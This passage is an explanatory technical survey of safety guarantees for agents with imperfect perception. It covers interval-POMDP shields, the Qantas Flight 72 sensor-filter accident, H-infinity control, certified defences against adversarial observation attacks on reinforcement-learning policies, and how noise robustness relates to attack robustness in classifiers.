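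Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call this control-based shift. They distinguish it from deployment shift, in which the error rates within a given state change, for example because of fog. The basic guarantee of conformal prediction does not hold under either kind of shift, though corrected versions exist for some kinds. Even adding a safety filter can cause control-based shift, because blocking some of the agent's actions changes which states it visits.

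### A shield built from intervals

Scarbro and Mangal avoid control-based shift by estimating a separate error rate for each state. In the driving example, the rates of 1% in the middle of the lane and 41% near the edge stay the same no matter how often the car visits each place.

Scarbro and Mangal use these rates in a shield, a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if it is too risky. Their model is an interval POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that cannot see the state and receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. The interval version gives a lower and an upper limit for each of these probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal assume that the dynamics are known exactly, that there are finitely many states and observations, and that the true probabilities lie within the intervals.

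The shield tracks every belief about the state that fits the history, and allows an action only if it is acceptable with probability at least β under all of them. In one of the paper's examples, the state is either 1 or 2, and state 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then produces an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. After this output, the probability of state 1 is between 0.54, using the least favourable values, and 0.87, using the most favourable. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6.

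The exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute after a few steps, so the shield uses a simpler set that contains it. The resulting guarantee has two layers of probability:

Pr over the logged data [ Pr( safe for H steps ) ≥ (βγ)^H ] ≥ λ

Here γ is the lowest probability that an acceptable action keeps the system safe for one more step, and λ is the confidence that all the intervals are right.

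The bound weakens quickly with time. In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, with γ = 1 and β = 0.95, the bound guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. The aircraft stayed safe in 66% of 200 runs when Scarbro and Mangal drew the error rates at random from the intervals, and in 73% when they searched the intervals for harmful rates. Guaranteeing 99% over 20 steps would require a β of 0.9995, at which the shield would probably block almost every action.

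Scarbro and Mangal also compared shields at the threshold where each failed least often. With randomly drawn error rates, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of taxiing runs, against 35.5% for a shield that treated the estimated rates as exact. In an obstacle-avoidance task, the figures were 6% and 16%. But the interval shield left the agent with no permitted action in 80% of the obstacle runs, against 52% for the simpler shield. The comparison does not count these stuck runs as failures, which is reasonable for a taxiing aircraft that can brake but would not be for one in the air. The interval shield was too slow to run on the two largest of the four tasks.

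The advantage in the taxiing task may be partly due to chance. The interval shield failed more often at the stricter threshold of 0.95 (34%) than at 0.90 (25.5%), and choosing each shield's best threshold after the runs overstates how well they all perform.

In a separate taxiing comparison that assumed no distribution shift, a conformal shield had a lower failure rate than the interval shield (12.5% versus 32%) but got stuck in more runs (85.5% versus 46%).

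The intervals are only wide enough to account for the limited amount of data, so they cover a change in conditions only if it is small. Collecting more data narrows the intervals, so they cover even smaller changes. With 20,000 clear-weather images and no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate falls from 1.8% to 0.02%, and a light mist could push the error rate above that. The theorem allows the error rates to vary from step to step within the intervals, but an attacker who can make the network misread a state every time raises the error rate for that state to 100%, which is outside the interval.

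### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched nose down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt into the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause to a filter that was very good at rejecting bad data (*In-flight upset*, 2011).

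The A330 has three units that supply air data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down. For most quantities, the computers used the middle one of the three values, which a single faulty unit cannot move far. But two of the three angle-of-attack sensors sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. When the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle value wrong even if the left sensor is correct. For angle of attack, Airbus therefore used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, and added checks against all three.

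If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the middle value, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next average without the usual checks. If a sensor strayed for more than one second, the computers rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.

| False data from one unit | What the computers did |
|---|---|
| A lasting jump | Held the old value, then used the other two units |
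| A steady drift | The same, once the drift was large enough |
| One short spike | Held the old value, then returned to current readings |
| More spikes during the hold | Ignored them |
| A short spike, then another 1.2 seconds after the first began | Used the second spike as valid data |

On Flight 72, unit 1 began sending spikes in all its data. In Airbus's reconstruction of the first dive, a false reading of 50.6° was present when a hold ended. The computers averaged it with the correct 2.3° from sensor 2 and got about 26°. In response, two protective functions moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, 10° nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' inputs had no effect on pitch. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and a second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

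The sensor itself was working, and there was no attacker. Unit 1 had probably been attaching the label of one quantity to the value of another. The ATSB never found out what triggered this, but judged outside interference, including from a nearby naval radio station, unlikely.

Airbus knew that spikes happened, but in its experience a flight had very few, if any. Two half-second spikes at random moments in a five-hour flight would have the dangerous spacing about once in 18,000 flights, but a hundred spikes in one hour would produce it once or twice on average. Airbus's safety analysis had considered a false angle of attack that forces the nose down, but found only one possible cause, two units failing together, and put the probability of that below one in a billion per flight hour. The calculation left out the case in which a single unit produces many spikes.

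Redundancy did not help much, because the backups shared the flaw. Each of the three main flight computers had two channels, with software that separate teams had written from the same specification. After the first dive, control passed to other computers that processed the angle of attack the same way, and one of them commanded the second dive.

Airbus had added the 1.2-second hold to fix another sensor problem, found on a test flight in 1991. The smaller A320 used an algorithm without the hold, and the same spikes would not have affected it significantly. According to the ATSB, engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking every kind of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially where one mode hands over to another. That would have meant searching for the worst input, however rare, which random testing would have been unlikely to find.

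### Frequencies, cost and ordinary operation

Even this accident was within the limit for how often such events may happen. European certification rules require more severe failures to be rarer. For a "hazardous" failure, which can seriously injure a few of the people on board, the limit is one in 10 million flight hours. The A330 and the related A340 had one such dive in 28 million hours. A single event is weak evidence about a rate, so the true rate could plausibly have been as high as two in 10 million. It was probably higher than Airbus's own target of one in a billion, because at that rate the chance of even one dive in 28 million hours would have been about 3%.

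Estimates like these let engineers compare a rare software flaw with an engine failure and decide which to fix first. A guarantee against every error of a given size does not provide such an estimate.

Guarantees against random noise also tend to require smaller margins and less computation. The robot that averages 25 independent readings needs a margin of 0.1 m. A designer who allowed for every reading being 0.5 m too long at once would need a margin of 0.5 m, although independent noise almost never produces that coincidence. In Scarbro and Mangal's experiments, the shield that treated error rates as exact ran in microseconds, while the interval shield took hundreds to hundreds of thousands of times as long. When observations almost identified the state, as in a pole-balancing task, every shield that could run kept the system safe in about 97% to 99% of runs.

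In ordinary operation, a known failure rate can also justify keeping a flawed system in service while engineers repair it. Within eight days of the accident, Airbus told A330 crews how to switch off a faulty unit, and it later removed the hold from the software. On 27 December 2008, before the new software was ready, a unit on another Qantas A330 began sending the same kind of spikes. The crew followed the procedure, which stopped the unit's air data, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

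## Guarantees against worst-case errors of limited size

A designer who doesn't know how often each error occurs can set a limit on the errors and prepare for the most harmful one within it. The limit can apply to the total energy of a disturbance, to each observation separately, or to all the changes in a run combined. Which of these the designer limits determines whether the guarantee holds or weakens as the run gets longer.

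### Limits on energy

H-infinity control limits the energy of the error z (the sum of its squared values over time) to at most γ² times the energy of the disturbance w. The smallest γ that works for every disturbance of finite energy is the system's gain. The bound holds even if w depends on the controller's actions.

Suppose a robot tries to stay in the middle of a corridor. At each step it measures its distance x from the middle, with a random error v, and corrects a fraction k of what it measured. Wheel slip w then pushes it sideways:

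x(t+1) = x(t) − k( x(t) + v(t) ) + w(t)

The gain from w to x is 1/k, and a long, steady push comes arbitrarily close to it. If v has a standard deviation of 0.1 m and w one of 0.01 m, the choice of k has these effects:

| Fraction corrected | Gain | Standard deviation of x under random noise | Shift under a steady push of 1 cm per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.2 cm | 10 cm |
| 1 | 1 | 10 cm | 1 cm |

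Correcting a tenth of the measured deviation is close to the best choice if all errors are random, because it averages out the sensor noise. Compared with that, correcting all of the deviation makes the robot three times as unsteady in ordinary conditions but only a tenth as sensitive to a steady push.

An H-infinity design can also deal with the flaw in Doyle's LQG example, the omitted push of (m − 1)u, because an energy bound allows a disturbance to depend on the controller's own command u. If γ is the gain from an extra push at the actuator to the command, each trip round the loop multiplies the omitted push by at most |m − 1|γ, so it dies away whenever |m − 1| is below 1/γ. With both of Doyle's gains at 20, an error of 0.25% reached the edge of stability, so γ must have been at least 400, and calculating it would have revealed the problem to the designer.

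The longer a disturbance persists, the looser the bound becomes on the deviation at any single moment. A steady push of 1 cm per step has a total size (the square root of its energy) of 0.1 m over 100 steps and 1 m over 10,000. For the robot with a gain of 1, the bound therefore allows a deviation of 1 m after 10,000 steps, although the push never shifts the robot by more than 1 cm. Engineers can instead limit the average energy per step, which allows the disturbance to continue indefinitely, but this still permits a large error at one moment if the errors at other moments are small.

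### What protection costs in ordinary conditions

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) examines linear systems whose disturbance has a random part and a worst-case part of limited average power. The worst-case part may depend on everything that has happened so far, including the random noise, but not on future noise. The problem reduces to LQG control without the worst-case part and to H-infinity control without the random part, so a designer can pick a controller between the two.

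The paper then proves upper and lower bounds on how much worse the robust controller performs than the LQG controller when only random noise is present and the controller can measure the full state. The upper bound grows if the actuators can barely move some part of the state. The lower bound is large if disturbances can strongly excite some part of the state while the LQG controller is running. Similar bounds hold for estimating the state, where the difficulty is a part of the state that barely affects the sensor readings. In simulations of systems with both weaknesses, each made the other worse.

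The same amount of protection can therefore require a small sacrifice on one machine and a large one on another. An engineer can calculate these properties from the model before deciding how much protection to build in.

### Attacks on what a learned policy observes

A policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns one by trial and error from rewards. A norm-bounded observation attack adds a perturbation δ(t) to each observation before the policy receives it. The true state does not change, but the agent acts on the altered observation, and the attacker tries to lower its total reward or make it break a safety rule. Researchers usually impose one of two limits:

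- **Per step:** no number in any observation changes by more than ε.
- **Whole run:** √( Σ ‖δ(t)‖² ) ≤ B, where ‖δ(t)‖ is the ordinary length of the perturbation at step t.

For an agent with one reading per step, a whole-run budget of 3 on the Euclidean norm of the errors allows a single reading to be wrong by 3, or 900 readings to be wrong by 0.1 each. A per-step limit of 0.1 rules out the single large error but allows the small ones to continue indefinitely.

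### Searching for the smallest harmful error

Verification software can prove that a network's output stays acceptable for every input in a small box. This is called open-loop verification because it covers one decision at a time. It does not show whether several altered decisions can together cause a crash, which closed-loop verification examines.

For a controller that chooses among a few actions, an exact search works like this:

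1. Start from one state, such as a collision, and work backwards in time (or start from a safe state and work forwards).
2. For each action, calculate the smallest error in the observation that would make the network choose it. This is zero for the action it would choose anyway.
3. Always extend the path that needs the smallest error so far, counting only the largest error on each path.
4. Stop when a path connects a safe state to an unsafe one.

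By then the search has tried every path that needs a smaller error, so no smaller error can connect that starting point to the other end within the path lengths considered. If the search stops early, the error level it has reached is still a valid lower limit on the error needed.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, and neural networks can replace its large table of turn instructions. On such networks, the search found a path to a collision with errors of at most 0.63% of each input's range, or about 2.3° for the bearing of the other aircraft. When only the bearing had errors, a collision required an error of just under 5°. The smallest harmful error was 7.1% in a formation-flying task and 1.6% in a pole-balancing task. No single wrong reading was enough to cause a failure in any of the tasks. Most of the paths to a collision required errors at more than three quarters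 of the steps.

The pole-balancing result also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence that a controller is safe. Three published attack methods first succeeded at error levels of 1.65%, 13.2% and 14.7%. An engineer who tested the controller at 10% with either of the two weaker methods would have seen no failures, although an error of 1.6% was enough to cause one.

Each of these minimums applies to only one starting point, and covering a whole region of starting points required sampling. The pole-balancing search covered only 15 steps. The formation controller chose from a few fixed settings, and the same errors brought a version with continuous controls close to a collision but did not cause one.

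### A certificate from added noise

Exact searches become slow for large networks and long runs. Randomized smoothing doesn't examine the network's internals. It makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the network on the noisy copies, and takes the majority answer.

Suppose there are two possible answers, and the network gives answer A for a share p of the copies, where p is more than half. An attacker then moves the input by a distance r. The noisy copies form a round cloud that moves with it, and some of them may cross the network's boundary between the two answers. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, identifies the worst possible boundary, which is flat and at right angles to the move. If a share p of the cloud is on A's side of a flat boundary, the cloud's centre is σΦ⁻¹(p) away from it.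 Here Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The move reduces the distance by r, so

share of A after the move ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

Answer A keeps its majority if the right-hand side is above one half, which means that Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ must be positive. The certified radius is therefore

r < σ Φ⁻¹(p)

At p = 0.99 the radius is 2.33σ. This holds for any network, because the derivation assumed the worst boundary it could have.

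### From one input to a whole run

The same formula does not apply to a whole run treated as one long input with noise added to every observation, because its derivation assumes that the attacker chooses the whole move before the noise is drawn. Suppose a run has two steps. The attacker leaves the first observation alone, then shifts the second up if the agent turns left and down if it turns right. The turn depends partly on the noise in the first observation, so the second shift does too, and the attacked runs form two groups shifted in opposite directions.

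An agent could also take a majority vote over many noisy copies at every step. The radius then protects each decision, even against an attacker who adapts. But a guarantee for the whole run requires a large enough radius at every step, and a single step without one can leave the run with no useful guarantee. This is a strict requirement in the video game Pong, where moves matter much less while the ball is far away.

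Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the outcome of the run directly. Their agent adds fresh noise to each observation once and acts on the result. If it succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then for every attacker with a whole-run budget of B,

P( success under attack ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Success can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as reaching a certain score or never leaving the road. The attacker may see all earlier states, observations, actions and noise.

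The formula is the same as for a single input, so adapting gains the attacker nothing in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues first prove that an attacker who makes random choices can do no better than one who follows a fixed rule. They then work backwards from the end of the run. Because the noise is spread equally in all directions, the worst case depends only on how far the attacker shifts the observation, not the direction. They can therefore move the attacker's remaining budget one step earlier without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this puts the whole budget into the first observation, when the attacker has no earlier noise to react to.

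They also construct a one-step game in which the bound is exact, so nobody can improve it without assuming more about the task or the policy. For p = 0.99, it gives:

| Whole-run budget B | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| σ | 91% |
| 2σ | 63% |
| 3σ | 25% |

### How long runs use up the budget

If one reading per step is off by a constant b, the error uses √(b² + b² + …) = b√T of the budget over T steps. When b is 0.1σ, it uses σ in 100 steps and 3σ in 900. An agent that takes ten readings a second reaches those totals after 10 and 90 seconds. If its p is 0.99 for both lengths of run, its guaranteed chance of success is 91% for the 10-second run and 25% for the 90-second run.

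Errors in images use up the budget much faster. The Pong frames in Kumar and colleagues' tests had 84 × 84 pixels, so changing every pixel by c moves one frame a Euclidean distance of 84c, and 100 frames a distance of 840c. A budget of σ therefore covers a uniform brightening of all 100 frames by only σ/840 per pixel, even though the smoothing noise typically changes each pixel by about σ.

For the robot that must stop short of a wall, the bound is almost exact. An offset of 0.1 m in 25 readings has a total size of 0.5 m. If the designer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m to every reading and widens the margin to about 0.24 m, 99% of stops succeed without the offset and about 91% succeed with it, which is also what the theorem guarantees. Without the added noise, a margin of 0.2 m would have led to only 3 failures in 10 million stops with the same offset. Smoothing is therefore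 a poor choice for a robot this simple, and makes more sense for a policy that is too complicated to analyse.

Kumar and colleagues tested four such policies, running each task 10,000 times to estimate performance without an attack. In pole balancing and in a version of Pong that ended after one goal, the smoothed agent's guaranteed performance was better than an unprotected agent's actual performance under attack. The smoothed agents performed far better under attack than guaranteed, but it was unclear whether the guarantee was too conservative or the attack too weak.

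The method gave no useful certificate for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has scored 21 goals. The bound must hold even for tasks in which one early error ruins everything afterwards, but each round of Pong depends very little on the one before. To do the same average damage over more rounds, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent cannot tolerate noise that grows at the same rate.

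Better training can raise an agent's certified return. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, note that this return quickly drops to zero as the attacker's budget grows. They train the network to widen the gap between the values it assigns to its best and second-best actions, so that a small change in its input is less likely to reverse their order. The certified return was up to twice that of earlier training methods.

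### Certifying more than the average

An average reward can hide a few disastrous runs. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a score that penalises variation in the total reward R:

(1/β) log E[ exp(βR) ], with β < 0

For small β, the risk measure is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a more negative β means more risk aversion. The attacker has one budget for the whole run. To make the worst case computable, the method replaces the set of possible attacks with a larger set of probability distributions, then estimates the resulting bound from simulated runs with 99% confidence.

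The tests used a simulated moon lander, pole balancing and a machine that wears out. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified scores than policies trained for the average, especially against large error budgets. This was true even when the certified score was the plain average. Too much risk aversion lowered the scores again. In the machine task, a cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change its decision, but an extremely cautious policy wastes money on repairs.

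Their calculation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that this covers the worst case when the budget limits the ordinary (Euclidean) length of all the changes together. The experiments used that limit and a stricter one, so the assumption looks reasonable for them. But the paper also allows budgets based on higher powers, which let an attacker do more by spreading the changes out. Under the same fourth-power budget, an attack spread evenly over 10,000 steps has ten times the ordinary length of one confined to a single step.

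### A fresh allowance at every step

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, let the attacker change every observation by up to ε and still prove safety for runs of any length. Their method is a filter for systems in which a neural network estimates the state, for example from a camera image. Before the system runs, they calculate which states are recoverable, meaning that some sequence of actions can keep the system safe whatever disturbances occur. At each step, the filter then does the following:

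1. It uses verification software to bound what the network could have estimated from any observation within ε of the one received.
2. It widens these bounds by the network's ordinary estimation error, which gives a set that contains the true state.
3. It lets the proposed action through if every state in the set would still be recoverable afterwards.
4. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the best outcome for the worst state in the set.

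The proof shows that if the true state is recoverable now, it will be recoverable after the next step. It requires a limit on the error at each step, but not on the total error across steps.

The proof instead requires that, near the edge of the safe region, one direction of control be safe for every state in the set. If an aircraft on a runway could be near either edge, steering in either direction might be fatal. The uncertainty must therefore be small, and the system has to check this while it runs. The theorem also covers only one control input and assumes a bound on ordinary estimation error. In Yun and Azizan's tests, such a bound failed badly on unfamiliar images.

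In a simulated taxiing task, an attack with ε = 0.021 drove an unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as it did in all 100,000 simulated runs consistent with the same observations. Each step took about 0.03 seconds to compute. Rober and colleagues also compared the filter with Dean and colleagues' barrier-function method, which was not designed for attacks, on a simple system with one state variable. At ε = 0.1 both were safe, but the barrier method was more cautious. At ε = 0.2 the barrier method could no longer find a valid action, while the filter still worked. The filter's main weakness is that the time needed to calculate the recoverable states grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the taxiing aircraft has only three.

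### When reward hides the danger

Safe reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn reward while keeping safety violations below a limit. This training alone doesn't guarantee how the policy will behave when its observations are altered. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attacked five such controllers in simulation, with a limit on how much each number in an observation could change. The attacker could not inspect or query the controller, and had only 20 recordings of safe runs and a simulator of the same task.

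In one task, a drone had to fly along a corridor without leaving it or going too fast. It broke no rules when nobody attacked, but at the attacker's largest budget it broke them in about 256 of 300 steps. Its reward rose from 829 to 964 as the budget grew, probably because flying too fast also earns reward. In a driving task, the car's reward hardly changed while its speeding violations rose from almost none to about 12 per run. A certificate for total reward could hold in both cases without limiting the violations. Kumar and colleagues' theorem can cover violations, but only if the designer defines success as a run without them.

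The attack also worked on a small real robot, forcing it off an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs. Random changes within the same size limit did so in none of five runs.

Of the defences Fan and colleagues tried, training on attacked observations gave inconsistent protection and made violations worse in the corridor task. Penalising the network for reacting to small changes worked better. In a task where a car drives in a circle, the best version of this penalty cut violations from 97 per run to fewer than one, or to 7.5 against an attacker who could see inside the network. The protection also lowered reward when there was no attack, from 1,137 to 553 in the corridor task.

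### Who chose the limit

Rober and colleagues use four values of ε, from 0.021 to 0.2, and give no evidence for any of them. An attacker who can alter camera images has no obvious reason to limit the changes to 0.021.

Fan and colleagues chose a separate error limit for each task. For one drone task, they show only the range in which a larger limit leads to more violations per run. Beyond that range, violations became more frequent per step, but runs often ended early, which left less time for violations. On the real robot, the limit of 0.1 applies to a compressed code for the camera image, whose units have no physical meaning. They assume that the attacker has compromised the robot's perception software, and someone with that much access could presumably change the code by more than the experiment's limit.

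Kumar and colleagues, like Li, Panda and Xiang, report certified performance for a range of budgets. A range is more useful than a single value, but whoever deploys the agent still has to decide which budget applies.

To estimate how large accidental errors can get, an engineer can heat a distance sensor, shake it, loosen its mounting and record how far the readings drift. Closed-loop verification gives the smallest error that could cause a collision, which the engineer can compare with the measured drift. If a bearing sensor is never off by more than 1° in such tests, and collisions from the relevant starting points require an error of at least 2.3°, there is some margin. This comparison doesn't help against someone who can write the bearing directly, because that person can enter any angle.

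## Whether robustness to noise predicts robustness to attack

An engineer can easily test an agent against noise by adding random numbers to its observations and counting the mistakes. Testing it against attack requires searching for the most harmful perturbation. An exact search is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. If robustness to noise implied robustness to attack, engineers could skip this search.

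Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, whose robustness to noise only weakly predicts robustness to attack. The reverse inference is stronger but has exceptions, and a certificate against attack often doesn't cover ordinary noise at all.

### Classifiers that survive noise but not attack

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained classifiers under both noise and attack. Three of them share a network design (ResNet-18) and a set of small pictures (CIFAR-10), and differ only in training. One was trained on ordinary pictures, one on pictures with random noise, and one by adversarial training, in which a search alters each picture to cause a mistake before the network is trained on it.

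| Training | Correct on clean pictures | Still correct, noise up to 0.03 | Still correct, noise up to 0.12 | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the two noise columns include only pictures that the model gets right without noise. The noise-trained model kept its answer under 99% of small random changes, but AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, defeated it on essentially every picture.

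A classifier can withstand random noise much larger than the attack that fools it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, attacked a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For 94.2% of the test pictures, they found a small change that caused a mistake. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those pictures, up to ten times as large as the one that had caused the mistake. For 97.5% of those pictures, none of the random changes caused a mistake.

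### Why noise has to be so much larger

A picture made of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. The classifier's decision boundary separates points that get different labels. The shortest harmful perturbation goes straight to the boundary, so its length is r, the distance from the picture to the boundary.

Random noise points in a random direction. The squares of its d components add up to the square of its length, so each squared component averages 1/d of that total. This means that about 1/√d of the noise's length points towards the boundary. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance r, the noise must be about √d times as long as r to reach it. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which makes √d about 390.

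Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this √d law and extended it to attackers with partial control. Suppose an attacker can combine only m randomly chosen directions, but picks the best combination. About √(m/d) of its length can point towards the boundary, so

shortest harmful perturbation ≈ √(d/m) × r

An attacker who controls 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one, and it may still be invisible. A perturbation can therefore be almost entirely random and still be dangerous. In one demonstration, the attacker could only overlay faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" on a photograph. For that many directions, the formula predicts a perturbation about 15 times as long as the shortest one. The network misclassified the altered photograph, which looked the same as the original.

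The proof holds only if the boundary is nearly flat. Fawzi and colleagues measure its curvature by the radius of the largest ball that can touch it from either side without crossing it. That radius must be at least 5d/m times r, which is 500 times r for an attacker who controls 1% of the directions, but over 750,000 times r for a single random direction in a 224 × 224 photograph. Their measurements on four networks matched the formula to within about 10%, but they did not test m below d/100. The law for purely random noise therefore has less support than the law for partial control.

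The experiments by Sutton and colleagues suggest that noise can do more harm than the law predicts. On CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, a random change ten times as long as r would reach a flat boundary less than once in 50 million tries. But 2,000 tries were enough to cause a mistake on about 41% of the attackable pictures. The boundaries may bend towards the picture, or the attack may have missed the shortest harmful change. If the change it found was about 60% longer than the shortest one, that alone could explain the 41%.

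They also construct a case without a gap, in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as d grows. Random noise then continues to cause mistakes at a steady rate. Such a classifier would not be useful, because tiny changes of any kind can make it fail. A useful classifier keeps some distance between its data and the boundary, and this distance prevents random tests from revealing its weakness to attack.

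### What mistakes under noise imply

A noise test that does turn up mistakes is more informative. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, also start with a flat boundary. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ per value has standard deviation σ in every direction, including the one towards the boundary, however many dimensions there are. If a fraction μ of the noisy copies crosses the boundary, then

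distance to the nearest mistake = σ |Φ⁻¹(μ)|

The geometry is the same as in the smoothing radius. With noise of σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 1%, |Φ⁻¹(0.01)| is 2.33, so the nearest mistake is about 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. In a CIFAR-10 picture, the noise has a length of about 0.1 × √3072 = 5.54, which is about 24 times that distance.

This sounds like the opposite of the √d law, because it treats noise and attack as two signs of the same weakness. Both follow from one boundary. Here it is 0.23 away, in a space of 3,072 dimensions:

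| Perturbation | Total length | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.05 | 2.8 | About 2 in a million |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 5.5 | 1% |
| Noise, σ = 0.23 | 13 | 16% |
| Straight to the boundary | 0.23 | Always |

Noise starts to cause frequent mistakes once σ is about as large as the distance to the boundary. By then, the noise's total length is about √d times that distance, a relation known as the √d law. Ford and colleagues work in reverse, inferring the distance from an observed error rate.

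An engineer who tested 10,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.05 would almost certainly see no mistakes, although a particular change one-twelfth as long as the noise always causes one. With no mistakes in 10,000 tries, the error rate is probably below 0.03%, which would put a flat boundary at least 3.4σ, or 0.17, away. The result does not show tolerance of every change as long as the noise, which has length 2.8.

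More testing barely helps, because the distance to the nearest error grows so slowly as the error rate falls. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with noise as strong as σ = 0.6, the nearest error can be more than 5 away only if the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵, which is too low to check by sampling.

Real networks have curved boundaries, so the formula was also compared with measurements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the measurements were close to the prediction. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one photograph of a panda, the network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest image with this wrong label is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at the label found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong label needed a change of only 0.024, so the rate of one kind of error can greatly underestimate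 how vulnerable an image is to attacks that accept any error.

For a curved boundary, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from a mistake, but it doesn't limit that distance for the clean picture. Whatever shape the set of mistakes has, at least half of the noisy copies lie within σ|Φ⁻¹(μ)| of a mistake. A classifier could, for example, be wrong only on points more than 5.71 from the clean picture. With σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies are that far out, and a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from a mistake, which is within the theorem's bound. But an attacker who starts from the clean picture has to move more than 5.71. The claim that noise errors imply nearby attacks on clean pictures is therefore an observation about trained networks, and it could fail for other classifiers.

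### From surviving attack to surviving noise

Robustness to attack implies robustness to noise, up to the perturbation length that the guarantee covers. If no perturbation of length up to 1 can cause a mistake, then no noise of length up to 1 can either. Ordinary noise can exceed this limit even when it is barely visible. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value has a length of about 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9, well outside a certified radius of 1. The certificate covers such noise only if its standard deviation is below about 0.0026.

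The noise may well be harmless. If the boundary is flat and at least 1 away, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value would have to move the input at least 100 standard deviations to reach it. But a classifier that is wrong everywhere beyond a distance of 2 from the input could have the same certificate and still get nearly every noisy copy wrong. An engineer who needs to know how the noise affects the classifier has to test that separately.

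In practice, adversarial training usually helps against noise. In the benchmark, every adversarial training method made models much more robust to noise than ordinary training did, and often more robust than methods designed for noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides robustness to noise as well, but that training for noise does not generally provide robustness to attack. They suggest that separate training for noise may have little practical use.

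The table's first column shows that the adversarially trained network misclassifies about 16% of clean pictures, which the noise figures exclude. Counting all pictures, it is right on about 84% under noise of up to 0.03, while the noise-trained network is right on about 93%. At 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, with about 80% right against 66%. For a camera with mild noise and no attacker, the noise-trained network is the better choice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* supports this in theory, proving that for some classes of problem, robustness to most perturbations needs no more data than ordinary learning and reduces accuracy very little, whereas robustness to all perturbations can lower accuracy and require arbitrarily more data.

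*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) offers a reason why training on attacks helps against noise. Training reduces a number called the loss, which is at least log 2, or about 0.69, whenever the classifier is wrong. The error rate under noise is therefore at most the average loss under noise divided by 0.69. Random sampling reduces that average slowly once most samples are harmless. The paper's method deliberately samples harmful perturbations, then gives the most damaging ones less weight to correct for the biased sampling. Without the weights, it becomes ordinary adversarial training. The weighted version consistently improved noise robustness in the paper's experiments.

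There are exceptions, though. Ford and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit network that had learned to resist small changes to every pixel, probably by rounding each pixel towards black or white. Its accuracy was 78.2% under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, against 96.9% for an ordinary network, and 27.5% against 81.4% when random pixels were set to black. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network did better than an ordinary one under most kinds of blur and noise, but much worse in heavy fog (44% against 77%) and at very low contrast (55% against 86%). Fog changes an image by far more than the limit used in training, so robustness within that limit does not guarantee robustness to fog.

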